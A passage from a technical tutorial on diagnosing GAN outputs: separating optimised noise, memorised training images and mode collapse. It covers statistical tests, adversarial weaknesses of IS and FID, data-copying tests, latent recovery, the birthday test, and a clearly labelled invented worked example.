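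| Loss of score after small changes | Small (R) | Larger than for real images (C) | Large if the score peaks sharply at the training item (D) | About the same as for unseen real images (R) |
| Fresh discriminator trained on the outputs | Rejects them at once (R) | Rejects them quickly (R) | Rejects them because they repeat (R) | Rejects them slowly (D) |
| Comparison with deliberately optimised images | Scores far lower (C) | Gives similar results in the other tests (R) | Behaves like other training images (R) | Behaves like unseen real images (R) |

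No single test separates all four accounts. Matched random images can rule out luck, for example, but a real photograph should beat them too.

### Matched random images

The most direct check on luck is to score many random images and count how many do as well as the output. These images should share the output's simplest properties, namely its pixel histogram (how often each brightness value occurs) and its frequency spectrum. One can make them in four steps:

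1. Apply a Fourier transform to the output and record the strength of each wave pattern.
2. Shift each wave by a random amount, using the same shift in all three colour channels, and convert the result back into an image. This scrambles the shapes but keeps the spectrum.
3. Rank the pixels in each channel by brightness and replace their values, in the same order, with the output's own values. This restores the histogram.
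4. Step 3 slightly disturbs the spectrum, so restore the recorded wave strengths and repeat step 3 until the image barely changes.

Plain static would be a poor control because discriminators often learn to reject it. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) distorted real photographs of house numbers and had discriminators from three GANs rate them. Noisy images received extremely low ratings at every noise level, and darkened images also did worse, but blurring made little difference. The researchers suspect that the discriminators had learned to reject high-frequency noise because generators often produce it early in training. A smooth but meaningless output could therefore score higher than static simply because it is smooth.

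Let $s$ be the output's raw score and $s_1, \dots, s_B$ the scores of $B$ matched random images. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \geq s\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the images that score at least as high as the output. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, uses the same formula for a test that compares whole sets of images. If none of 1,000 matched images scores as high, $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001. If four do, $p$ is about 0.005.

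A small p-value is misleading if the researcher picked the output for its high score. Among 10,000 random images, about ten would score higher than all 1,000 controls by chance. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the output before looking at its score, or by comparing the best of 10,000 outputs with the best of 10,000 matched images. Nearly identical outputs from a collapsed generator count as one observation, however many there are.

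A large p-value does not rule out optimisation, because the controls have the same histogram and spectrum as the output. If the generator exploits the discriminator with a particular colour balance, every control has that colour balance too. A regular checkerboard is an extreme case because nearly all its strength is in a few waves. Shifting those waves mostly just moves the checkerboard, so the controls may score as high as the output. Repeating the test with controls that match only the histogram, or only the spectrum, would show which property is responsible for the score.

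An output may outscore every control because of the generator's architecture, since even an untrained convolutional generator produces smooth textures that scrambled images lack. Outputs from the same generator with random weights are therefore a useful second control. An output can also outscore random images and still be rejected by the discriminator. If the matched images score between 0.001 and 0.01 and the output scores 0.05, the p-value is small, but the output still scores far below real images.

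### Held-out discriminators and other checkpoints

If an output exploits the peculiarities of one discriminator, other discriminators should score it lower. Olsson and colleagues designed a round-robin tournament to rank generative models, and it also suits this test. Every generator is paired with every discriminator. Each discriminator scores a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and every image it misjudges counts as a win for the generator. A win rate of 0.5 means the discriminator does no better than chance.

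They first ran the tournament within one training run, using 20 saved versions of each network. In the resulting grid of win rates, exploitation would appear as generators that beat the discriminator from the same point in training but lose to the others. An overall win rate can hide this pattern because it averages over all opponents. It also counts misjudged real images as wins, so a test for exploitation should report results for generated images separately.

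Discriminators from separate runs, trained on the same data with different starting weights and against different generators, give a cleaner comparison than other checkpoints from the same run. Those checkpoints are not fully independent. A later one may have trained on almost the same output and learned to reject it, and that rejection could be correct even for a good picture if the generator was producing it too often. An earlier one has not trained on the output, but it may be worse at telling real pictures from generated ones.

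Raw scores from different networks are not on the same scale, so ranking the output among unseen real images under each discriminator is better. Suppose an output scores higher than 60% of those images under the discriminator that trained its generator, but higher than only 1% under each of ten others. Its high score is then probably specific to that first discriminator. Pathak and Dufour found this pattern on MNIST with a frozen classifier in the generator's loss.

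Discriminators can judge outputs from unfamiliar generators reasonably well. In a larger tournament, Olsson and colleagues compared five GANs and an autoregressive model, which builds an image one pixel at a time. Three of the GANs also supplied discriminators. The ranking broadly matched the researchers' visual impressions, even for the autoregressive model, whose errors look different from those of a GAN.

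A discriminator's judgements are not always informative. In a toy experiment by Olsson and colleagues, a GAN learned to reproduce a Gaussian distribution almost perfectly, and its discriminators were no longer useful from iteration 8,000 onwards. The researchers replaced them with discriminators from a Chekhov GAN, which trains each network against several past versions of its opponent, and these could still recognise the outputs of earlier generators. Before relying on a held-out discriminator in a test for exploitation, one should therefore confirm that it separates unseen real images from ordinary bad outputs.

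A discriminator also isn't specifically trained to reject inputs unlike anything in its training data. Olsson and colleagues point out that it learns which of two distributions an image resembles more, even if the image is very different from both. In their distortion experiment, a few small black rectangles lowered the ratings more than covering much or all of the image did. They tentatively suggest that sharp edges are more typical of real images than of generated ones. A meaningless pattern might therefore pass several held-out discriminators because none of them learned to reject it.

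Another reason high scores under other discriminators are weak evidence of realism is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. StyleGAN2 generators that fooled one ResNet-50 classifier also fooled nearly all the others. Using held-out discriminators with different architectures makes this less likely but does not prevent it. Olsson and colleagues note that a high win rate also does not show that the outputs are varied.

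Low scores from the other discriminators can also mislead. If the original discriminator memorised a training image that the held-out discriminators were not trained on, a generated copy of that image will also score much lower under them. Training all the discriminators on the same images avoids this. Batch normalisation can also cause a false result, because it may make an image's score depend on the other images in its batch. Olsson and colleagues removed it from their main discriminators because it was unclear which images should supply the averages. Scoring the output in a fixed batch of real images would at least keep the other images constant.

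### Small shifts, blur and added noise

A score that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels should fall when that arrangement changes slightly. To measure this, one applies $K$ small random changes $T_1, \dots, T_K$ to an image $x$ and calculates the average loss of raw score:

$$\text{loss}(x) = s(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(T_k(x))$$

The changes might be shifts of one pixel, slight blurring or faint noise. Using raw scores is important because probabilities near 0 and 1 barely move even when the score changes a lot. For example, a fall in raw score from 9 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.993.

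The same measurement on real images serves as a control. Olsson and colleagues found that faint noise greatly lowered the ratings of real house-number images, so a similar fall for a generated image would not be suspicious. Blur barely affected the real images, perhaps because many house-number photographs are already blurry. A large fall after slightly blurring a generated image would therefore be more informative for this dataset, though this might not be true of sharper photographs.

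Each kind of change can miss some forms of optimised noise:

- Faint random noise barely affects a pattern aligned with the weights of a linear discriminator, so the high score survives even though it comes entirely from optimisation.
- A one-pixel shift would destroy the alignment in that linear case if neighbouring weights are unrelated. A convolutional discriminator applies the same filters across the image, however, so a repeated texture could keep most of its score.
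- Blurring removes fine patterns but leaves large ones, such as a smooth swirl, almost unchanged.

Faint noise or JPEG compression was enough to damage CycleGAN's hidden signal, which shows that an optimised pattern can be fragile. The network that used this signal was a generator, so the result may not carry over to discriminators. Training with augmentation could also make a pattern more robust, because a pattern that fails after a small shift is rewarded less than one that survives it.

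Memorised samples can produce the same result as optimised noise. If the discriminator's score peaks sharply at the training images, as in one of Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments, an exact copy would lose most of its score after a tiny change. It is therefore best to measure the drop in score for both training images and unseen real images. An output whose score drops much more than those of either group is a good candidate for optimised noise. If its score drops about as much as those of the training images, searching the training set for its nearest neighbour would be a sensible next step.

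### A fresh discriminator on frozen outputs

Another approach is to freeze the generator and train a new discriminator from scratch to separate the generator's outputs from real images. If the new discriminator has the same design as the original and quickly learns to reject outputs that the original accepted, the original's mistake probably came from its training history. If it doesn't learn to reject them, the design could be unable to detect the defect, or the outputs could be good.

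Final accuracy is of little use on its own, since Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators reached 100% even against a DCGAN with very good samples. The speed of learning is more informative, since Schäfer and colleagues found that new discriminators improved more slowly against better CIFAR-10 generators. One can record accuracy on unused images after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates, then compare the curve with those for a good generator and for plain noise. As a further control, one can train the network to separate two sets of real photographs. Its accuracy on unused images should stay near 50%, and higher accuracy suggests a flaw such as different file compression in the two sets.

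Repetition alone makes the outputs easy to reject. If a generator always returns the same excellent photograph of a dog, a fresh discriminator only has to recognise that photograph. To test for this, one can make slightly altered copies of an unseen real photograph, about as similar to one another as the generator's outputs are, and train a fresh discriminator on them as if they were generated. If it learns to reject them as quickly as one trained on the generator's outputs, repetition is enough to explain the result, and the outputs need not be meaningless.

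Odena warns that even a minor defect will also dominate the test if it appears in every sample. A faint checkerboard from upsampling could make convincing faces as easy to reject as static. He suggests training a critic that cannot detect the main defect, then repeating the process to produce an ordered list of defects. For a checkerboard, one could blur both real and generated images before training the next discriminator. If that discriminator learns slowly, the checkerboard was the main difference. If it still rejects the outputs at once, they have a larger problem.

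A newly trained network can miss large differences between sets of images when the sets are too small. Chen trained small classifiers on features from a pretrained network to separate two sets of 200 real images each. When one set lacked two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the classifier test detected the difference in only 15% of trials, while a test based on FID detected it in 93%. When half of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet were missing, the rates were 30% and 94%. Real images are often scarce, and splitting them between training and testing leaves even fewer for each. Failing to separate small sets is therefore weak evidence that a generator covers the data.

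### Optimising pixels on purpose

The tests above need a positive control, a set of images known to be optimised noise. One can make it by starting from matched random images and changing their pixels to raise the original discriminator's score. Li and colleagues describe a standard multi-step attack of this kind. Written for a discriminator's raw score $s$, each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \text{clip}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla s(x^k))\right),$$

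where $\alpha$ is the step size and clipping keeps the pixels in their legal range. A useful stopping point is the average score of real images, which Li and colleagues also use as a target, because images with absurdly high scores would be easier to identify than the outputs under investigation.

The researcher then runs the other tests on these images. Suppose held-out discriminators reject only 40 of 100 deliberately optimised images. The transfer test would miss most optimised noise of this kind, so an output that passes it could easily be optimised noise. If the discriminators reject 98 of the 100, passing is stronger evidence that an output is not this kind of noise. Images changed by the same amount in random directions serve as a negative control, since their scores should rise only slightly.

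A successful attack shows that the discriminator has a weakness but not that the generator exploited it, since a generator cannot change every pixel independently, as an attack can. A closer control is to freeze the discriminator, train a copy of the generator against it and collect the copy's outputs once their scores match those of real images. BigGAN's collapse against a frozen discriminator shows that this can produce bad images that the discriminator accepts. Some of the copy's outputs may be real improvements, so people would need to inspect them before using them as examples of optimised noise.

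If the attack fails, the discriminator may be robust or the search may have been too weak. A nearly flat score gives the attack no useful direction, even if a high-scoring pattern exists elsewhere. Starting from several random images and trying different step sizes reduces this risk. Another check is to start from generated images that the discriminator already scores almost as highly as real ones. If the attack cannot raise even those scores, the procedure may be faulty.

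### Why a quality metric cannot decide

A standard quality metric might seem to offer a shortcut, since meaningless images should score badly. But the usual metrics rely on a pretrained classifier, Inception, and optimisation can fool that network too. The Inception Score is

$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, KL(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y))\right),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image and $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over all the images. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000. It reaches the maximum when the classifier is certain about every image and each class occurs equally often.

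In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) came close to that maximum with images that depict nothing. They started from random pixels and, for each class in turn, took 100 small gradient steps to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. The resulting images scored 986.10. Starting from a GAN's outputs instead gave a score of 900.15, although the images looked no more natural than before. Real ImageNet validation images scored about 63 to 66.

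The high scores came from the optimisation, not from the noise itself. Barratt and Sharma measured the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions, which can be at most about 10 bits. It averaged 6.51 bits for random images and 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation images, so the classifier was usually far from certain about random noise. The score also depends on the version of the network. Two implementations with almost the same accuracy scored the same set of CIFAR-10 images at 9.74 and 10.85.

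Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* that noise can get a good FID and photographs a bad one. For the noise, they started from random pixels and took 100 gradient steps to match each image's Inception features to those of a real photograph. For the photographs, they moved the features as far as possible from their original values while changing no pixel value by more than 0.01. They ran similar attacks on the Inception Score.

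| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered real images | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Real images changed by at most 0.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

By FID, the ImageNet noise is almost indistinguishable from real photographs, while barely altered photographs appear to have nothing in common with them. (The Inception Score of 250.74 for ImageNet is also about four times the value from Barratt and Sharma, so scores from different papers should not be compared directly.)

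FID's reliance on means and covariances is another weakness. Chen exploited it by optimising 512 noise images as a set, without matching any image to a particular photograph. The noise images had an FID of 24.7, better than the 58.6 for unseen real images. The real images scored so high because small sets inflate FID.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, used the same weakness to hide a complete mode collapse. They took 4,096 copies of one image and altered each so that its features moved towards a different target. The targets lie in pairs on opposite sides of the average of the real features, one pair for each of the 2,048 main directions in which those features vary. If every copy reached its target, the weighted set would have the same mean and covariance as the real features, and its FID would be 0. The optimisation reduced FID to 11.2% of its starting value without visibly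 changing the copies.

Several newer metrics correct one weakness or the other. Alfarra and colleagues replaced the Inception network with a version trained on adversarial examples. When they attacked ImageNet photographs with the same limit of 0.01, the distance was 4.5 or 21.0, depending on the strength of the training, instead of 7,929. For comparison, visible Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave 16.65 under the more robust version. These tests used attacks that make good images score badly. To detect optimised noise, a metric also has to resist attacks that make bad images score well.

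MIND, the metric from Berthet and colleagues, compares Inception features in more detail than FID does. It projects the real and generated features onto many random lines, sorts the values along each line and measures the gaps between the real and generated values. MIND was more robust than FID, but their attack still reduced it to 31.1% of its starting value while targeting only the mean and covariance.

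Chen's alternative, ZID, combines several measures of how similar the images within each set are. It then shuffles the real and generated labels to estimate how large a score chance alone would produce. The optimised noise scored 17.2 and unseen real images 0.86, and none of 499 shuffles matched the noise's score. ZID can also indicate whether the generated set varies less than the real one, which helps detect collapse. However, the noise had been optimised to fool FID, so the result does not show how ZID would perform against an attack designed to fool ZID.

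MIND and ZID would probably both have trouble detecting Alfarra and colleagues' noise, because they only improve how features are compared, and each noise image has nearly the same features as a real photograph. Computing the metric with several different networks would help, because an attack on one may not transfer to the others.

GAN training does not normally optimise the generator against Inception, so an ordinary FID value does not result from a direct attack. But researchers often use metrics such as FID to choose checkpoints and settings, and Barratt and Sharma warn that such selection also tends to favour adversarial examples, so the metric is no longer an independent check. Even a metric not used for selection describes a whole set of images, so it cannot show whether the discriminator accepted a particular output because of optimisation.

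## Tests that separate memorised samples from new ones

The discriminator gives an exact copy of a training image the same score as the original, because the two are the same input. Training pushes that score up whenever the original appears in a batch of real images. It does not directly raise the score of a new image of equal quality, which may therefore score lower, particularly if the discriminator has memorised its training images and rejects many others.

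The formula for the optimal discriminator implies that a generator can safely copy training images as long as it spreads its copies over many of them. Suppose a training set of 1,000 images stands in for $p_{\text{data}}$, so that each image has a probability of 0.001. If the generator copies all 1,000 equally often, the discriminator gives every output a score of 1/2, as in the ideal end state of the game. If the generator copies only one image, that image scores $0.001/(0.001+1)$, or about 0.001. A new image scores 0, however realistic it is.

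A discriminator can give high scores to copies of training images without leading the generator to produce them. The generator can find those copies only by following the discriminator's gradient, which almost vanishes between sharp peaks in the score.

Repetition and copying are separate properties. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, give an example of each without the other. A generator that perfectly reproduces one of two equally common Gaussian clusters misses half of the data but doesn't copy any of it. A generator that returns randomly chosen training items produces only copies, but it doesn't miss any part of the data. A generator can also repeat one picture that is in no dataset. Comparing the outputs with one another reveals repetition, while comparing them with the training set reveals copying.

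### Nearest neighbours

The simplest check for copying is to find the training image closest to each output. The result depends on how one measures distance. A very small Euclidean distance between pixel values is good evidence of a copy, but a large distance does little to rule one out. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) shows that mirroring a photograph of a face can be enough to make the search miss the original.

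Distances between the features of a pretrained network tolerate such changes better, but they can also be small for images that are similar without being copies. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) used pixel distance in *When do GANs replicate?* because they wanted to prove that GANs copy and needed a measure that would not exaggerate the copying. Their supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), compares the measures for GANs trained on 1,000 photographs of flowers, with thresholds set so that each measure flags roughly the same share of outputs. The pixel matches were nearly perfect, but one person who checked the matches based on Inception features rejected 60% of them for BigGAN and 94% for StyleGAN2. With features from a network trained on the flower images, the rejection rates fell to 11% and 39%.

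A sensible procedure is to search by pixel distance first, including mirrored and slightly shifted versions of each training image, and then use features to shortlist looser copies for a person to inspect.

Neither distance means much without a baseline, because centred photographs of faces are all fairly close to one another, as are pictures of plain sky. Real images held out of training show how close a new image gets to the training set by chance. If 1% of held-out images fall within some distance of a training image and 12% of generated ones do, the excess needs an explanation. The baseline fails if the same photograph is in both the training and held-out sets, which is a risk with CIFAR-10 because it contains many duplicates.

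In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) recommend a calibrated distance, which compares an output's distance from its nearest training image with its distance from other training images. An output at a distance of 5 from its nearest training image is suspicious if the next nearest are at 20, but not if fifty others are at 6. They found this more reliable than the automated memorisation tests they tried, although it takes a lot of manual work and tuning.

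### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues turn the comparison with held-out images into a statistical test. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its nearest training image. The researcher calculates $d$ for $n$ held-out images and $m$ generated ones, then compares every generated image with every held-out one. $U$ is the number of these $mn$ pairs in which the generated image is further from the training set. If the generator matches the data distribution, $U$ should be about half of $mn$. The test statistic is

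$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

A value far below zero means the outputs are closer to the training set than new real images are, which suggests copying. A value far above zero means they are further away, which suggests the generator fits the data poorly. For example, 100 generated images and 100 new real images form 10,000 pairs. If the generated image is further from the training set in only 3,500 of them, then $Z_U = -1500/409 = -3.7$. Chance alone would rarely produce a value that low.

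A single value of $Z_U$ can hide copying, because a generator may copy in one region and produce distorted images in another. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training set into cells of similar images with a clustering algorithm, $k$-means, and calculate $Z_U$ in each cell. Their summary statistic, $C_T$, averages the results, weighted by each cell's share $P_n(\pi)$ of the held-out images:

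$$C_T = \frac{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)\, Z_U(\pi)}{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)}$$

The sums leave out cells that contain too few generated images. In a model of handwritten digits, one cell had a $Z_U$ of $-8.54$ and another $+3.30$. An average can cancel such differences, so the values for individual cells are worth checking too. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that this method can still miss copying if it occurs in regions that $k$-means cannot isolate, and proposes an algorithm that is guaranteed to detect it given enough data.

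To check that the test works, Meehan and colleagues used a model whose copying they could control. It picks a training point at random and adds Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$, so its samples approach exact copies as $\sigma$ approaches zero. On simple two-dimensional data, $C_T$ was close to zero at the best value of $\sigma$ and fell sharply at smaller values. FID was almost the same for the best model and for one that only copied. On handwritten digits, $C_T$ wrongly indicated that the best model was slightly overfitted, so small negative values should be interpreted with caution.

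Meehan and colleagues then tested BigGAN on three ImageNet classes: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. Users can discard extreme values of $z$, which gives better but less varied images. $C_T$ stayed well below zero until the generator used almost the full range of $z$. The researchers conclude that BigGAN puts too much probability close to its training images. However, they had only 50 held-out images per class, enough for just three cells.

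Stein and colleagues found a more serious problem with this interpretation when they calculated $C_T$ using real images that the models had not been trained on in place of the training set. If $C_T$ measured copying, it should have moved close to zero. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it stayed close to the values for the actual training set. They attribute this to $C_T$ responding mainly to a loss of variety. A generator that produces only typical dogs will be close to any large collection of dog photographs, even one it was not trained on. Discarding extreme values of $z$ makes outputs more typical, so BigGAN's negative scores may not reflect copying at all.

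This replacement is a useful control because a score that is strongly negative for the training set but near zero for unseen images is much better evidence of copying. Stein and colleagues also suggest swapping the roles of the training and generated sets, so that the test measures whether training images are closer to the outputs than held-out images are. The swap removed the sensitivity to mode collapse, but the score still did not track the number of copies well.

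### Latent recovery

Webster and colleagues also start from real images and look for them among the generator's possible outputs. For each real image $y$, they search for the random vector whose output matches it best:

$$z^*(y) \in \arg\min_z \|G(z) - y\|_2^2$$

They run this search for training images and for held-out ones, then compare the remaining errors. A generator that has learned the data in general should reconstruct both equally well. If it has memorised training images, it should reconstruct those much better. The researchers summarise the difference as

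$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{median error on held-out images} - \text{median error on training images}}{\text{median error on held-out images}}.$$

They also compare the two full distributions of errors with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest difference between the cumulative distributions. They count a p-value below 1% as overfitting. The search can recognise a mirrored copy because the generator can usually produce the mirrored face too.

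The test needs a model known to memorise. Webster and colleagues used GLO, which has no discriminator. It assigns a fixed random vector to each training image and trains the generator to reproduce that image. The table gives their results on photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Model | Training images | Median error, training | Median error, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97.0% |
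| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 17.5% |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% |
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% |

The test found no overfitting in the GANs, but it also found none in GLO trained on 26,000 images. CycleGAN, whose loss rewards reconstructing training images, had a gap of 47.5% when trained on 256 images. Webster and colleagues could not train a good ordinary GAN on so few images, so their finding of no overfitting in GANs applies only to fairly large training sets.

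The search can also fail. It could not reconstruct even the outputs of a progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, although a perfect $z$ exists for each of them. For another GAN, it plausibly reconstructed 68% of training images, and 98% when it started from ten different points. One should therefore check that the search recovers generated images before interpreting its errors on real ones.

The tests can also miss rare copies. If a generator has memorised 100 of its 26,000 training images, neither the median error nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will change noticeably, so the smallest errors are worth examining separately. Even an exact reconstruction shows only that some $z$ produces the image, and random sampling may almost never draw that $z$.

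Latent recovery is closely related to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether an item was in a model's training set. Such attacks rely on overfitted models responding differently to items they trained on. A GAN's discriminator can reveal this difference. Based on how often BigGAN's discriminators accepted training and validation images, an attacker who labelled accepted images as training images and rejected ones as new would be right about 73% of the time on an equal mixture. But the generator may not have copied any of the images that the discriminator memorised.

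### The birthday test

In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, use the same effect to estimate how many different images a generator can produce. Their test has these steps:

1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 closest pairs.
3. Have a person decide whether any of the pairs are duplicates.
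4. Repeat with new batches, and change $s$ until about half the batches contain a duplicate.

If the generator produces $N$ different images equally often, the probability that a batch contains no duplicate is approximately $e^{-s^2/(2N)}$. Setting this to one half gives

$$N \approx \frac{s^2}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72\,s^2.$$

For $s = 400$, this is about 115,000. Arora and Zhang use the simpler estimate $s^2$, which gives 160,000. A GAN's outputs vary continuously, so duplicates do not have to be identical, and the result depends on what the person checking the images counts as a duplicate.

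| GAN and data | Batch size with duplicates about half the time | Estimated number of images |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 115,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 721,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 500 | 180,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats | 100 | 7,200 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 50 | 1,800 |

ALI is a GAN that also learns to turn images back into random vectors. The faces come from CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs, so the DCGAN's estimated variety is smaller than that of its dataset. The aeroplanes, cats and cars come from CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images of each, and the estimate for cars is less than a third of that.

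Arora and Zhang compared each duplicate with the nearest image in the training data, and the two were clearly different. These GANs therefore repeated images that they had not memorised, which the theorem on limited support allows. In a rough test of that theorem, Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of increasing size. Variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off.

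Unequal probabilities make the estimate too low. If image $i$ has probability $p_i$ and no single image dominates, the test estimates roughly $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which equals the number of images only when all are equally likely. One very common image can distort the result much more. Among 900 bedrooms from a DCGAN, Arora and Zhang counted 43 with the same noise pattern. At that rate, a batch of 35 would contain the pattern at least twice about half the time, which gives an estimate of 880 images even if no bedroom ever repeats. When Arora and Zhang ignored the noisy images, the closest remaining pairs did not look similar.

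Removing the dominant image and repeating the test on the rest can reduce this problem. Running the test on held-out real images would also show how often near-duplicates occur in the real data. The automatic search has the opposite bias, because every duplicate it misses raises the estimate.

The bedroom result is a rare published count of a repeated, meaningless output. It was reported without discriminator scores, so we can't tell from it whether the discriminator accepted the pattern. Arora and Zhang interpret the result as a form of underfitting.

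### How often GANs copy

Feng and colleagues found that the share of generated images that copied training images fell approximately exponentially as the training set grew. They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on subsets of three datasets, with between 200 and 8,000 faces, 1,000 and 8,189 flowers, and 200 and 30,000 bedrooms. They generated 1,024 images from each model and counted as copies those within a fixed pixel distance of a training image. The share of copies also fell as the data became more complex, which they measured by estimating how many independent directions the images vary in.

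With 1,000 training images of flowers, 89.75% of BigGAN's outputs and 63.08% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies. These figures, from the supplement, use a looser threshold than the main results, so they may include some outputs that only resemble a training image. On MNIST, both GANs produced copies even with the full dataset. *When does GAN replicate?* attributes this to the simplicity of handwritten digits. A fixed threshold could also count some new digits as copies, because two people's 1s can be almost identical. Comparing held-out digits with the training set would show how often this happens.

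In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, people rated image quality high when the training set was tiny, lower when it was medium-sized, and high again when it was large. Feng and colleagues suggest that a medium-sized set is too large for the generator to memorise but too small for it to learn how images vary. Good images from a small dataset are therefore a reason to check for copies of the training images.

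These results are compatible with those of Webster and colleagues, whose GANs were trained on at least 26,000 photographs of faces, because Feng and colleagues found widespread copying mostly with far fewer images. Small datasets do not always lead to copying, though. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports an experiment with three Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, where smaller training sets led to outputs further from the training data.

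Stein and colleagues searched for copies on a larger scale, generating 100,000 images from each of 41 models, including GANs and diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, most of the models produced some exact copies. On ImageNet, FFHQ and the bedroom dataset, they found no conclusive evidence of exact copying by any model. They did find looser copies, with the same content but different pixels, on ImageNet and the bedroom dataset. These made up less than 0.5% of the outputs of DiT-XL-2, a large diffusion model. The search was not designed to find images assembled from parts of several training images.

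Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the main concern in research on copying. According to Stein and colleagues, earlier work found diffusion models particularly prone to memorisation, mostly when the training set is small or contains duplicates. In their own tests, both diffusion models and GANs copied CIFAR-10 images. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) write in *SolidMark* that existing metrics for diffusion models have biases that depend on the dataset and are poor at determining whether a model has memorised a specific image. They propose a method that gives each image its own memorisation score.

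### Metrics that reward copying

A copied training set does well on the usual quality metrics. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a "model" that returned the training images. It also measured how many copied images it takes to beat a GAN trained on small ImageNet pictures.

| Metric | GAN, CIFAR-10 | Copied training set, CIFAR-10 | Copied images needed to beat a GAN, ImageNet |
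|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 | 32 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 | 1,024 |
| CNN divergence against test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 | More than 1 million |

A generator that only repeated 32 photographs would thus get a better Inception Score than a GAN that the researchers expected to produce at least 100,000 distinct images. FID requires more variety, but still very little. Comparing the outputs with test images instead of training images does not solve the problem, because copied photographs are real and so resemble any other sample of real photographs.

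The difficulty is the same as in the birthday test. Suppose a metric needs only $m$ images for an accurate result. A generator that samples from $m^2$ stored images will more often than not produce $m$ images without a duplicate, so the metric can hardly distinguish it from a generator with unlimited variety. To penalise copying, a metric must be computed on a very large number of outputs.

The CNN divergence adapts the fresh-discriminator test to detect memorisation. It trains a new discriminator on up to 25 million generated images and uses the final loss as the score, which penalises a generator that keeps returning the same 50,000 images. The test was easier to pass when the discriminator had a quarter as many channels per layer, and 32,768 copied ImageNet images were then enough to score better than the GAN.

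The method has its own bias. Gulrajani and colleagues gave it a loss that is also used to train GANs, which may be why it ranked their GAN above two other kinds of model. The new discriminator can also memorise a small test set, which distorts the score. But the scores of 64 GANs on 10,000 test images correlated strongly with their scores on 1.29 million, so this distortion may not matter much for ranking similar models.

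### An invented generator

Suppose a GAN trains on 20,000 photographs of dogs, with another 4,000 held out, and then partly collapses. The researcher saves both networks at that moment and generates 2,000 images. Of these, 1,200 show almost the same brown, fur-like swirl, and the other 800 look like dogs. The table gives invented results for each group.

| Measurement | Swirls | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
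| Share of held-out photographs that a typical output outscores, saved discriminator | 70% | 35% |
| The same share, average of ten held-out discriminators | 1% | 30% |
| Batch size with duplicates about half the time | 2 or fewer | 120 |
| Outputs with a near-exact match in the training set | 0 of 1,200 | 96 of 800 |

The repeated swirl makes the outputs as a whole seem to have almost no variety. A batch of three contains two swirls 65% of the time, which would suggest that the generator can produce about six images. For the dogs alone, a batch size of 120 gives an estimate of about 10,400 images, roughly half the size of the training set.

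The swirl passes the first test for exploitation, since the discriminator scores it higher than most real photographs. The other discriminators, which were trained on the same 20,000 photographs, give it very low scores. A search of those photographs by pixels and features, including mirrored versions, finds nothing like the swirl, so it is not a memorised sample. None of 1,000 random images with the same histogram and spectrum scores as high, and neither do textures from an untrained copy of the generator. Optimisation against this discriminator is therefore the best explanation for the swirl's score.

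The dogs need a closer look. Only 2 of 800 held-out photographs are as close to the training set as the 96 matches, so chance does not explain them. A person confirms that they are copies of 90 different training photographs. The data-copying test agrees. Among the 640,000 pairs of generated dogs and held-out photographs, the generated dog is further from the training set in 281,600, or 44%. That gives

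$$Z_U = \frac{281{,}600 - 320{,}000}{9{,}240} = -4.2.$$

$Z_U$ rises to $-0.5$ when 2,000 of the other held-out photographs replace the training set. If the generator were only producing typical dogs, $Z_U$ would have stayed clearly negative, so the original result points to copying.

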